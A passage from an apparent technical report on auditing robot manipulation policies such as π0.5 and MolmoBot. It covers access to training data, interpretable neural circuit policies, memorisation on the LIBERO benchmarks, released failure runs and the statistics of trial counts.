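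Even a perfect set of features would not let the reviewer count what was in the training data. The engineer can test π0.5 on handles at 108 centimetres, but cannot find out whether Physical Intelligence recorded a thousand such handles or none. Outsiders found the repeated instructions in BC-Z because they could open the files. Physical Intelligence may have labelled its own recordings much more carefully, but nobody outside the company can check a sample.

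MolmoBot's door trials show how released training data helps a reviewer test an explanation for a failure. The robot grasped the handle in all three attempts at one door, but in only one of six at the other two, which both had handles on the right. *MolmoB0T* suggests that this is because right-hand handles are rare in the training data. This explanation is tentative, because the paper's log lists only one of the five misses as a grasping failure and attributes the others to collisions, joint limits or faulty hardware. A reviewer can at least check whether right-hand handles are rare by counting left-hand and right-hand handles in the released demonstrations. A reviewer who saw π0.5 fail in the same way could confirm the weakness on more doors, but could not count the handles in its training data, which has not been released.

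Auditors can trace a behaviour to its source in the part of π0.5's training data that is public. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a feature that becomes active when a grasp has failed and the robot is about to try again. The researchers searched the public DROID recordings for moments that activated it and found them in about 6.5% of episodes. They then fine-tuned π0.5's base model on DROID again, leaving those moments, 1.38% of the training signal, out of the loss.

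To test the new policy, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. This time increased from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds over 15 trials according to the paper's table, but from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds over five trials according to its text. Leaving out the same amount of data at random had a much smaller effect, 4.3 seconds in the table. The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials.

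This is close to what an accident investigator would want: a behaviour, a feature that accompanies it, the recordings that activate the feature, and a retraining run to check the connection. But the search covered only the last stage of training. The retrained robot still eventually reopened its gripper, and it may have learned to do so from the 10,000 hours, which the researchers could not search.

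### The same architecture with different data

How much the missing data matter is difficult to judge from π0 alone. MolmoBot-Pi0 offers a comparison. Ai2 trained it with Physical Intelligence's public code and π0's architecture, but entirely on simulated demonstrations. In the 120 real tabletop trials that also compared MolmoBot with π0.5, it did far better than π0-DROID:

| Room | MolmoBot-Pi0 | π0-DROID |
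|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Kitchen | 16 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Bedroom | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Office | 15 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| All | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 11 of 120 (9.2%) |

*MolmoB0T* attributes the gap to the data. That is largely right, since a difference of 45 trials is far too big to be chance and the two policies have the same design. But the experiment is not perfectly controlled, because Ai2 chose its own training settings and froze the part of the network that processes images to keep it from adapting to the look of the simulator.

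Camera placement also favoured MolmoBot-Pi0. DROID's recordings come mostly from cameras at the robot's left or right shoulder, and three of the four rooms had the outside camera elsewhere. This is an effect of the data too, but a narrow one that an adopter could avoid by moving a camera. In the kitchen, where the camera was in its usual place, the gap shrank to 16 successes against 6, and π0.5 beat both with 19.

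The comparison also doesn't show that simulated data are better in general. The trials tested picking things up and putting them down, and Ai2's demonstrations consist largely of those tasks, done with the same arm. π0 learned from many robots and tasks, including folding laundry, and no one tested MolmoBot-Pi0 on that task.

Reading every line of the code would have given a reviewer no reason to predict 9% for one policy and 47% for the other. Running the weights exposes the gap within days, but explaining it requires the training data, and only part of π0's is public. For the same reason, outsiders cannot fully explain why π0.5 did much better than π0 in these trials. Physical Intelligence improved its methods between the two, and outsiders can measure the total gain but not how much of it came from different recordings.

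### Reasons to withhold the data

*MolmoB0T* assumes that a person needs about three hours to record one usable hour of real demonstrations, because of mistakes and the time spent resetting the scene. At that rate, 10,000 hours of data would take 30,000 hours of work, or $750,000 in wages at an assumed $25 an hour, excluding the cost of robots. The paper puts the cost of simulated data at $2 to $5 per hour, or less than $30,000 for the whole MolmoBot dataset, and this lower cost makes the data much easier to give away.

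The stronger commercial reason for secrecy is that competitors would get the recordings for nothing. Cost alone is a weak reason, since the money is already spent and hosting the files is cheap by comparison. The MolmoBot-Pi0 result supports the stronger reason, because if the architecture and code are public and the data make most of the difference, then the data are the trade secret. But this justifies withholding the recordings more than withholding facts about them. The company could publish how many doors, kitchens and camera positions the data include, and a competitor would still have to record its own data, though outsiders would have to take the summary on trust.

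Privacy is a good reason to withhold some recordings. A robot that learns to tidy bedrooms films them, and blurring faces doesn't hide a home's layout or contents. Once the files are public, nobody can withdraw them. Privacy is not a reason to withhold recordings from the company's own laboratories or from simulated houses. For real homes, the argument also depends on what the company promised the residents. DROID's developers published recordings from 564 real environments, so large public collections are possible when the people involved agree beforehand. A company that asked only for permission to train on the footage can't easily go back and ask for permission to publish it.

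Misuse is the least convincing reason for withholding the training data. Someone who wanted a robot to do harm would find a working policy more useful than 10,000 hours of video and joint positions, and the policy is already public. The data could help an attacker find situations that the training never covered, where the robot is likely to fail, but it would also help the office's engineer keep the robot out of those situations.

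### Showing the data to an assessor in confidence

A developer can also let an outside assessor examine the data without publishing it. The assessor would sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the developer's servers, so that no recording leaves the developer's systems. If the developer finds even that too risky, the assessor could write the analysis scripts and the developer could run them and return only the counts. Casper and colleagues' argument for giving assessors access to training data, code and documentation applies even if the public has no access.

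This would answer most of the questions that can't be answered from the weights alone. An assessor could run the same checks that reviewers run on public datasets, including attribution on the full training set. Competitors would not get the data, and only the assessor would gain access to the footage of private homes, whereas a public release would let anyone see it.

The main weakness of hiring an assessor is that nobody else can repeat the work. Xing and colleagues found the shortcuts in Open X-Embodiment because the files were open to anyone with an idea to test, and no contract told them where to look. A hired assessor examines what the agreement covers, in the time the developer pays for, and may need the developer's consent to publish an unwelcome result. If a regulator or a group of customers paid instead, the assessor would be under less pressure, but the audit would still depend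 on one team's ideas.

The assessor also has to confirm that the company has presented all the data, not a cleaned-up selection. The company could publish a hash of the complete dataset on the day it releases the weights, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents. The assessor could rerun part of the training on the company's machines to check that the weights came from those data.

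An adopter's questions are often too specific for a general report to answer. The office wants to know about lever handles at 108 centimetres on doors that open towards the robot, and no assessor would think to include that. Under a standing arrangement, adopters could send such questions to the assessor and receive counts of matching recordings. The assessor would have to refuse very narrow questions, since asking about a particular combination of furniture could identify a home. The engineer could compare the count with the robot's failures, but could not watch the recordings.

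## A driving controller with 19 neurons, built to be read

Researchers inspecting π0.5 look for readable features in a network that was not designed to be readable. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, instead designed a network small enough for a person to follow and trained it to keep a car in its lane. It uses 19 control neurons and 253 connections. MIT CSAIL, one of the laboratories involved, presented it in the announcement *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* as a system that humans can understand, in contrast to a "black box".

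### From camera image to steering

The paper draws on a doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020), which gives the details. A stack of convolutional layers, which respond to patterns in small patches of an image, reduces each camera frame to 32 numbers, called features. The features feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed a single motor neuron that sets the steering. The layout imitates the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*.

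Before training, a program links each neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer and makes each link excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. The command neurons also link to one another, which gives the network a short memory. The finished network has about half the links this layout allows.

Each neuron holds one number, $x_i$, which it updates six times per camera frame:

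$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{c_i\,x_i + g_i\,r_i + \sum_j s_{ij}E_{ij}}{c_i + g_i + \sum_j s_{ij}}$$

This is a weighted average of the neuron's previous value, its resting value $r_i$, and the values $E_{ij}$ towards which its incoming links pull it. The weight $s_{ij}$ of a link depends on how active neuron $j$ is. Take a neuron at 0.2 with $c=4$, $g=1$, a resting value of 0 and one link that pulls towards 1. Its next value is 0.16 if the link is inactive ($s=0$) and 0.58 if the link is active with $s=5$. Strong input also makes the previous value count for less, so the neuron reacts faster.

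The policy learned by imitating a person who drove a Toyota Prius around a private test track for about 94 minutes. It learned to reproduce the curvature of the driver's path, and training gave extra weight to bends.

### Comparison with larger networks

Hasani compared the policy with two recurrent networks, which also carry information from one frame to the next, and with a convolutional network that uses only the current frame. The recurrent networks had the same image layers as the policy.

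| Network | Weights in image layers | Weights in control part | Error on held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy (19 neurons) | 79,420 | 1,065 | 3.22 |
| LSTM (64 neurons) | 79,420 | 24,897 | 3.17 |
| CT-RNN (64 neurons) | 79,420 | 6,273 | 3.43 |
| Convolutional network | 5,068,900 in total | – | 4.28 |

The errors come from recordings of public roads and varied so much between test sets that the differences between networks mean little. The 19-neuron network did about as well as the others, despite its size. Its layered wiring seems to matter, because the error rose to about 5.2 when Hasani wired the neurons entirely at random or connected them fully.

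The networks differed more on the test track. The network steered while the car drove at a steady 16 km/h, and a person took over whenever the car left the road. The researchers then added random noise to every pixel, and at the highest level its standard deviation was more than half the range from black to white. As the noise increased, the car left the road less often with the neural circuit policy than with the other networks. The LSTM had the lowest error on recordings but performed badly with noise on the track, so a reviewer who saw only the error on recordings would have picked the wrong network.

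This evidence comes from only two or three laps per noise level, as the thesis gives two in the text and three in a figure caption. The team had also recorded the training data on the same track, so the test shows little about how the policy would drive on unfamiliar roads. Hasani nevertheless concludes that it can drive in "previously unseen environments".

### Reading single neurons

To find out what each neuron does, Hasani coloured a map of the track by the neuron's activity at each point. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns, while a second made small corrections on the straights. Similar maps showed how quickly each neuron reacted.

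He also looked for patterns of joint activity among the neurons. In the neural circuit policy, a single pattern accounted for 92% of the variation in activity, compared with 51% in the LSTM and 60% in the CT-RNN. Size may explain part of this gap, since the researchers did not drive the car with a 19-neuron LSTM. But size does not explain all of it, because the convolutional network reached 83% with 1,100 neurons in the layers that correspond to the control part.

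In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), a statement on the results, Hasani said that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The maps don't establish this, because a neuron that is active in every left turn may cause the turn or only respond to it. A reviewer could test this by switching the neuron off and driving the lap again. A modern policy has billions of weights, too many to test this way, but testing each of the 19 neurons and every pair would take 190 laps, or much less time in a simulator.

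A reviewer would also have most of the material needed for an audit. According to its data statement, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* comes with public code and data from the test drives, and Lechner provides the full 193 GB dataset on request.

### The image layers

The control part holds just over 1% of the policy's weights. Nearly all the rest are in the image layers, whose 32 output features are unlabeled. A reviewer can trace a left turn back from the motor neuron to, for example, features 7 and 21, but must then work out what in the camera image made those features rise. If feature 7 responds to the shadow of a particular row of trees, the car will be steering by a spurious cue even though the 19 neurons look sensible.

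Hasani studied the image layers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network responds to. His method averages the outputs within each convolutional layer, enlarges the averages to a common size and multiplies them together, so the map is bright where all the layers responded. The neural circuit policy's map was brightest at the road's horizon, while the LSTM and the convolutional network responded mostly to the roadsides. Noise also changed the neural circuit policy's map less than it changed the other networks' maps.

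These maps show where the image layers respond, but they are calculated without the 19 neurons, so they can't show what the policy does with the information. People must also decide where a driver should look. The thesis treats the horizon as the right place and counts attention to the roadside as a shortcoming of the convolutional network. But in the statement on AIhub, Hasani said his own networks looked at "the curbside and the horizon" and called this highly desirable.

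Lane-keeping at constant speed is also an unusually simple task. It has one output, whose correct value depends on about the last second of road. The office's door robot has to find a handle, grasp it, pull along an arc and move its base, for doors that differ in height and hardware. No one has shown that a network of 19 neurons, or even 1,900, could do that and stay readable.

### Scoring how readable a policy is

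The designers called the controller readable in 2020 based on their own judgement. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tried to quantify readability in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. Two of them, Hasani and Daniela Rus, had also worked on the original policy.

Their method runs a policy and records each neuron's activity alongside facts about the world, such as the car's distance from the lane centre. For each neuron, it then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the activity from those facts. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "less than 0.2 metres from the centre and pointing slightly left". In a readable network, each rule should belong to one neuron. The researchers measure this with the mutual information gap, which in simplified form is

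$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_a,P_k)-I(z_b,P_k)}{H(P_k)}$$

where $P_k$ is one of $K$ rules, $z_a$ is the neuron that reveals most about whether the rule applies, and $z_b$ is the runner-up. $I$ and $H$ are information and entropy in bits, as in the formula for the link between table colour and task. If a rule has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best neuron reveals 0.8 bits about it and the next best 0.3, the rule contributes 0.5. A high score means that a reviewer can watch one neuron for each behaviour.

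The researchers compared neural circuit policies with five other kinds of small network on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Information gap: neural circuit policy | Information gap: best other network | Rules per neuron: neural circuit policy | Rules per neuron: best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.365 | 0.306 | 3.45 | 4.70 |
| Running on two legs | 0.216 | 0.188 | 3.94 | 5.62 |
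| Driving from camera images | 0.390 | 0.195 | 4.12 | 3.88 |

Neural circuit policies came first in 13 of 18 comparisons (six measures on each of three tasks). Most of the exceptions were in driving, the task the policies were designed for, where another small recurrent network had fewer and simpler rules.

The method can also help a reviewer investigate failures. In the running robot, one command neuron peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip forward, so an operator could use it as an alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people choose the facts the trees may use, and that each rule covers only one moment. If a driving neuron responded to a guard rail, the tree would still describe it in terms of lane position. The scores also leave out the image layers. The researchers did not include human readers, relying instead on an earlier study in which people understood shorter rules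 faster.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also proposed a way to compare policies without human judges. They used the time a computer takes to calculate one action as a stand-in for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python, because optimised software libraries would otherwise hide the differences.

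A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A large decision tree takes a long time to read but is quick to use, since each decision follows only one path. A small neural network can be shorter than the tree, but every decision uses the whole network.

### Turning a network into a program

Kohler and colleagues applied these measures to about 40,000 simple policies that they had distilled from neural networks. In distillation, a "student" policy learns to copy a trained network. The most effective procedure runs the student, records the action the network would have taken in each situation the student reached, adds these records to the training data and retrains the student. It worked better than copying only the network's own runs, which rarely include the situations that a student's mistakes lead to.

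One student controls a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley. The whole policy is three weighted sums of position $p$ and velocity $v$, and the car takes the action with the largest sum:

- push left: $0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$
- do nothing: $-0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63$
- push right: $-0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the sums are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes the car right. At the same position and velocity −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes the car left. Near the bottom of the valley, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is how a person on a swing gains height. A reviewer can work this out with a calculator in a few minutes.

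Simpler policies did not always perform worse. No kind of policy was best everywhere, as trees gave the best trade-off on the video game Pong and small neural networks did on a moon-landing task. The approach failed on larger inputs. Simple policies could solve Pong, which has 20 input numbers, but none solved the game Seaquest, which has 180. Seaquest's inputs were still the positions of known objects, whereas the 2020 driving policy received images of 200 by 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 numbers.

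The valley car's policy is also readable because the reader knows what $p$ and $v$ represent. If the same three sums used unnamed features, they would get the same score for time and size, but the reviewer would learn much less from them.

### Control code written by AI agents

A program can get named inputs from a camera by calling a separate perception model. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that write such programs. The code might use SAM3, a network that outlines whatever object a phrase describes, to find a red cube, and then call a motion planner to move the gripper there. Programs by experienced human programmers succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials. None of the 12 AI models matched that rate with one attempt and only basic functions to build on, but they succeeded more often when they could see the results and revise their code. Newer agents do better. *Embodied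 First Exam* (2026) cites work in which agents including GPT-6 Astra wrote planning programs that also solved new instances of a problem.

A door-opening program of this kind would let the office's engineer answer some questions easily. Suppose it discards any detected handle above 105 centimetres as a probable error. The engineer can find that line, see in the revision history when it was added, and write a unit test, which runs one function on chosen inputs. A test with an invented handle at 108 centimetres would fail within a second, without a robot or a door. Retraining a neural policy can change every weight at once, so comparing two versions line by line does not reveal a specific rule change like this one.

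The perception model is still a neural network with its own training data. If SAM3 outlines a reflection instead of the handle, the gripper misses the handle even if the program is correct. But the program receives the outline as a separate result, so the engineer can save and inspect it. Fu and colleagues ran programs both with exact object positions from the simulator and with real perception models. A reviewer could use the same comparison to distinguish faults in the code from faults in perception.

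The agent that wrote the code is harder to audit, especially if it keeps working while the robot runs. In earlier systems, the finished program determined what the robot did next. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) presents a system in which each program carries out one complete motion and then returns control to the agent, which picks the next motion and can revise the programs. A reviewer who reads the programs learns which motions are available, but not which ones the agent will choose. The deployment record would have to include the agent's decisions and the exact code that ran for each motion.

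Agents do not always produce readable controllers, either. *Embodied First Exam* also describes a system in which coding agents train neural policies on real robots, reaching 99% success on tasks such as organising a box of pins. In *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's Docca (2026) describes the trend as agents creating "interpretable code" for robots, but the same announcement introduces GR00T 2, a learned model whose skills agents can call from their programs. A program that called such a skill to open the office door might be two lines long, but the engineer would still have to test the skill to learn whether it could grasp a handle at 108 centimetres.

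## LIBERO, a benchmark whose scores hid memorised movements

An adopter who cannot read a policy usually looks first at its success rate on a shared benchmark. LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a single Franka arm, is the most popular. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Many VLAs score above 90%, and several reach 97%. A policy can get such a score largely by repeating movements from its training demonstrations, and scores often collapsed when researchers changed the tests.

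### Test scenes that match the training scenes

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another. VLA developers usually instead fine-tune a policy on the 50 demonstrations supplied for each task, then test it on the same tasks. The usual test has 40 tasks in four suites. In Spatial, the robot fetches a bowl from various places; in Object, it puts various groceries in a basket; in Goal, it does different things with a few kitchen objects. Long consists mostly of two-part tasks. Each task is run 50 times, so the score is an average over 2,000 runs.

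*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and definition of success as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. When Jiang and colleagues ran three policies 10,000 times each on fresh starting positions from LIBERO's generator, success rates changed by less than a percentage point. The policies had therefore not just memorised the official test cases. The problem is that LIBERO draws all its test cases from a very narrow range.

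How far copying alone can go is clear from an experiment with no trained policy at all. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, each with the movements that followed it. At test time, their program finds the stored moments most similar to the present one and averages their movements:

$$\hat a=\sum_i \alpha_i a_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

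Here $a_i$ is the stored movement, $d_i$ measures how much moment $i$ differs from the present, and $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count. With $\tau=1$ and two matches at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the gripper moved 2 cm in the first and 4 cm in the second, it now moves about 2.5 cm.

This lookup succeeded in 91.7% of runs. It beat π0 and SmolVLA in the same tests, although π0.5 reached 97.7%. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower score, 80.6%, for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that had not been fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

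Jiang and colleagues scored even higher, between 92.4% and 100% on the four suites, with a network of 90 million weights that cannot process text and receives a task number instead of the instruction. They caution that a high LIBERO score is not enough to show general skill, though a policy with a high score may still have it.

### LIBERO-PRO: moved bottles and nonsense instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task. To find out what the models had learned, they changed the objects' appearance and starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings.

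In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements.

Success rates above 90% fell as low as zero when objects were moved or the task was changed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4 units. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. Policies that could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks also failed when one instruction combined them.

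Zero is the worst case, however. Tang and colleagues report that π0.5 averaged 53.3% on LIBERO-PRO across new tasks, swapped positions, reworded instructions and restyled objects. It did worst on new tasks in familiar scenes, succeeding in 0.75% of runs. An open reasoning model that Tang and colleagues trained by trial and error in the simulator, without demonstrations, succeeded in 57.4% of runs on those tasks. That model scores only 74.4% on ordinary LIBERO, so a buyer who wanted a robot that follows new instructions would have chosen the wrong policy by relying on the LIBERO score.

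The nonsense instructions are weaker evidence of memorisation than the moved bottle. A policy has no correct response to "xxx", and repeating the scene's usual task is a reasonable default if nobody trained it to refuse. Safety engineers still need to know about this behaviour, because a garbled command may not stop the robot.

Jiang and colleagues object more generally that the changed scenes lie outside the range of LIBERO's training data, so a lower score may show that a policy generalises poorly, rather than that developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The distinction matters when assigning blame for the inflated scores, but under either explanation the LIBERO score does not apply to the door robot's office corridor.

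### LIBERO-Plus: which changes hurt most

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how seven kinds of change affect ten policies and introduces a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. The averages below are calculated from its results for each policy. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a later method that lets it produce movements faster.

| What changed | Average success, ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
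|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 30.5% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting pose hurt performance by far the most. Some of the camera changes were large, moving the camera to as much as twice its original distance or swinging it around the scene by 15 degrees or more, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. For an adopter whose camera is bolted to a wall, the results for the smallest shifts are the most relevant.

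With a camera on the robot's wrist, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from new viewpoints was 59.7%, compared with 16.8% without one. The wrist camera also explains why darker rooms did little harm to some policies. Three of them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the researchers blacked out the other camera.

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions had little effect partly because models ignored the words. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite and got much worse only on Long. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to fetch the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot usually went for the soup. The model had learned to rely on the scene as a shortcut, as a model trained on pooled robot data could rely on the table colour.

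More varied training data fixed some of this. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations with the same kinds of variation and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with new viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%. With new starting poses, it still scored only 30.3%. Because the new training data resembled the test, even the large gain with new viewpoints is little evidence of how the model would handle a kind of change absent from both.

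### Newer policies and LIBERO-MOR

Policies released since then do better, but not enough to make the ordinary score trustworthy. Grachev and colleagues ran nine VLAs on 420 of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blur, delayed commands and false position readings, each at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 runs.

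| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus sample | LIBERO-MOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | 62.7% |
| MolmoAct 2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | – |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 94.9% | 80.2% | 57.4% |
| Lookup, no trained policy | 91.7% | 82.4% | – |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | – |
| π0 | 71.9% | 42.9% | – |

The lookup did better than seven of the nine VLAs on the altered tasks, so a good LIBERO-Plus score doesn't rule out that a policy is mostly reusing its demonstrations either.

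In LIBERO-MOR, covering part of the camera image was the most harmful disturbance, leaving the policies with an average of a third of their normal success rate. False gripper-position readings and delayed commands came next among the disturbances that hurt every policy. Other weaknesses were specific to certain policies. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%, while π0.5 still succeeded 69% of the time.

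The overall LIBERO-MOR figures warrant caution because success fell sharply even when the disturbance was almost imperceptible. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 95.0% of undisturbed runs but only 61.5% of runs with very light image compression, and slightly more, 67.0%, with heavier compression. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one extra object on the table but 93.0% with five. Chen and colleagues do not explain this pattern. Something else may differ between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, which a reviewer could check by running the disturbance code with its strength set to zero. Comparisons between disturbance strengths are safer, such as the fall in π0.5's success from 65.0% to 34.5% and then to 0.5% as motion blur increased.

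### What the re-tests required

Outsiders could run all these tests because LIBERO's simulator, task files and demonstrations are public. Zhou and colleagues could remove the salad dressing by editing a scene, and Grachev and colleagues could build a lookup from the demonstrations. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus are also public, so a developer or a buyer can run them on a new policy.

The researchers also needed the policies' weights, but not the private recordings behind π0.5, because they were measuring its behaviour rather than tracing its cause. Jiang and colleagues could re-run only a few policies because most developers do not publish both the weights and the evaluation script that produced the reported score. Without the script, an outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the policy is worse than claimed or whether they scaled its movements wrongly.

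Developers also rarely publish the result of each run. Using only the average scores, Jiang and colleagues could show a statistically significant improvement for just 19.8% of new LIBERO records. Many of the others may have been real improvements, but the published averages were not enough to tell.

### Seven policies on real arms, with the failures published

Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released every scored run from ArmnetBench, a set of tests on real robots. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each of 12 tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a tea towel, then trained or fine-tuned seven policies on the recordings. The robots were low-cost SO-101 arms at three workstations in one room. An operator labelled each of the 3,118 runs successful, suboptimal or failed, and 73.4% were failures.

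*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports that π0.5 had the highest success rate in the main trials, 47.6%, and SmolVLA the lowest, 15.0%. MolmoAct 2 scored nearly the same as π0.5 on LIBERO but succeeded in only 18.9% of these trials. Such rates also depend on how well the team fine-tuned each policy. The ranking changed from task to task. Diffusion Policy, fourth overall, opened a lamp's door in 73% of trials, compared with 23% for π0.5. No policy pushed a cable into its clip in any trial.

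Failures like these are seldom public. Robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, because a policy that learns by imitation would copy the mistakes in a failed run. Test runs do produce failures, but developers usually publish only the success rate. Selvaraj and colleagues compared eight other real-world benchmarks, none of which had released its runs as a labelled collection. Developers also have little commercial reason to publish recordings of their robots failing.

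A reviewer can often learn more from a failed run than from a successful one. Unlike a success rate, it shows whether the gripper missed the object, dropped it or went to the wrong one. Comparing policies then helps narrow the cause. If all seven fail at the cable clip, the reviewer would first suspect the task, the arm or the demonstrations. If one policy opens the lamp and another trained on the same 50 recordings does not, the cause is probably a difference between the policies.

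The release also includes the trained weights and the demonstrations, so a reviewer could use an attribution method such as CUPID to look for the demonstrations that contributed to real failures. This would work best for Diffusion Policy and ACT, two smaller policies that did not begin as large pretrained robot models.

Selvaraj and colleagues cut the recordings of successful runs at the moment of completion but let failed runs continue until the operator stopped them, so a program trained to detect failures could learn to recognise long videos instead. They did not record where the objects started, so a reviewer cannot check whether failures cluster in one part of the table. One camera was out of position and another slightly blurry for every policy except MolmoAct 2. Because the files do not mark which 2,518 runs count towards the ranking, nobody can recompute it exactly.

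### How much a number of trials can show

Each policy had about 30 trials per task in ArmnetBench, and many robot papers report 20 or fewer. A confidence interval expresses how uncertain such results are. It is a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For an observed success rate $p$ in $n$ trials, one common version, the Wilson interval, is

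$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

In *HandUMI* (2026), a study of robots that learned to fold towels, one policy succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts. With $p=0.6$ and $n=20$, the formula gives 0.58 ± 0.20, or 39% to 78%. A second policy succeeded in 7 of 20, which gives 18% to 57%. Two equally good policies would show a gap this large about one time in five, so these trials are only weak evidence that the first policy is better.

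More trials narrow the interval slowly, because halving its width takes about four times as many:

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% |
| 1,200 of 2,000 | 58% to 62% |

Safety claims usually concern rare failures, and a run of trials without any failure is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

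$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and it is why 30 door openings without a failure still allow a failure rate of nearly 10%. To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, the office would need about 3,000 openings without a failure. That is nearly as many runs as ArmnetBench includes across seven policies and 12 tasks, but the office would need them all for one policy on one task. At a minute each, they would take 50 hours. If the robot failed once, the total needed would rise to about 4,700.

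Such a bound covers only the conditions of the trials, so any change to the model or its setting weakens the evidence. Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights and may raise or lower its failure rate. Remounting a camera changes the images the policy receives, and the LIBERO-Plus results show that this can greatly affect performance even when the weights stay the same.

After each change, the office can still run a useful test of 20 trials in an afternoon. If a new camera position had cut the robot's success rate from 97% to 60%, the robot would succeed in 18 or more trials in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The test would therefore expose a drop that large, but it would not restore the claim of one failure in 1,000. That would take another 3,000 openings without a failure, unless the engineer had good reason to think the change could not affect the result.

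## The limits of checking MolmoBot's 1.7 million simulated demonstrations

Finding rare faults in training data takes as much work as finding rare failures in robot trials. MolmoBot's dataset contains 5,704 hours of demonstrations. A reviewer who watched eight hours a day would need about 713 days, or nearly three working years, to see every demonstration once from one camera. Watching every view would take more than 13 working years, because the Franka recordings have five camera views and the RB-Y1 recordings have three.

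### Watching a sample

A reviewer can instead watch a random sample. By the rule of three, which also applies to door openings, if a fault occurs in a share $q$ of the demonstrations, the reviewer has to watch about $3/q$ of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The demonstrations last 11.7 seconds on average.

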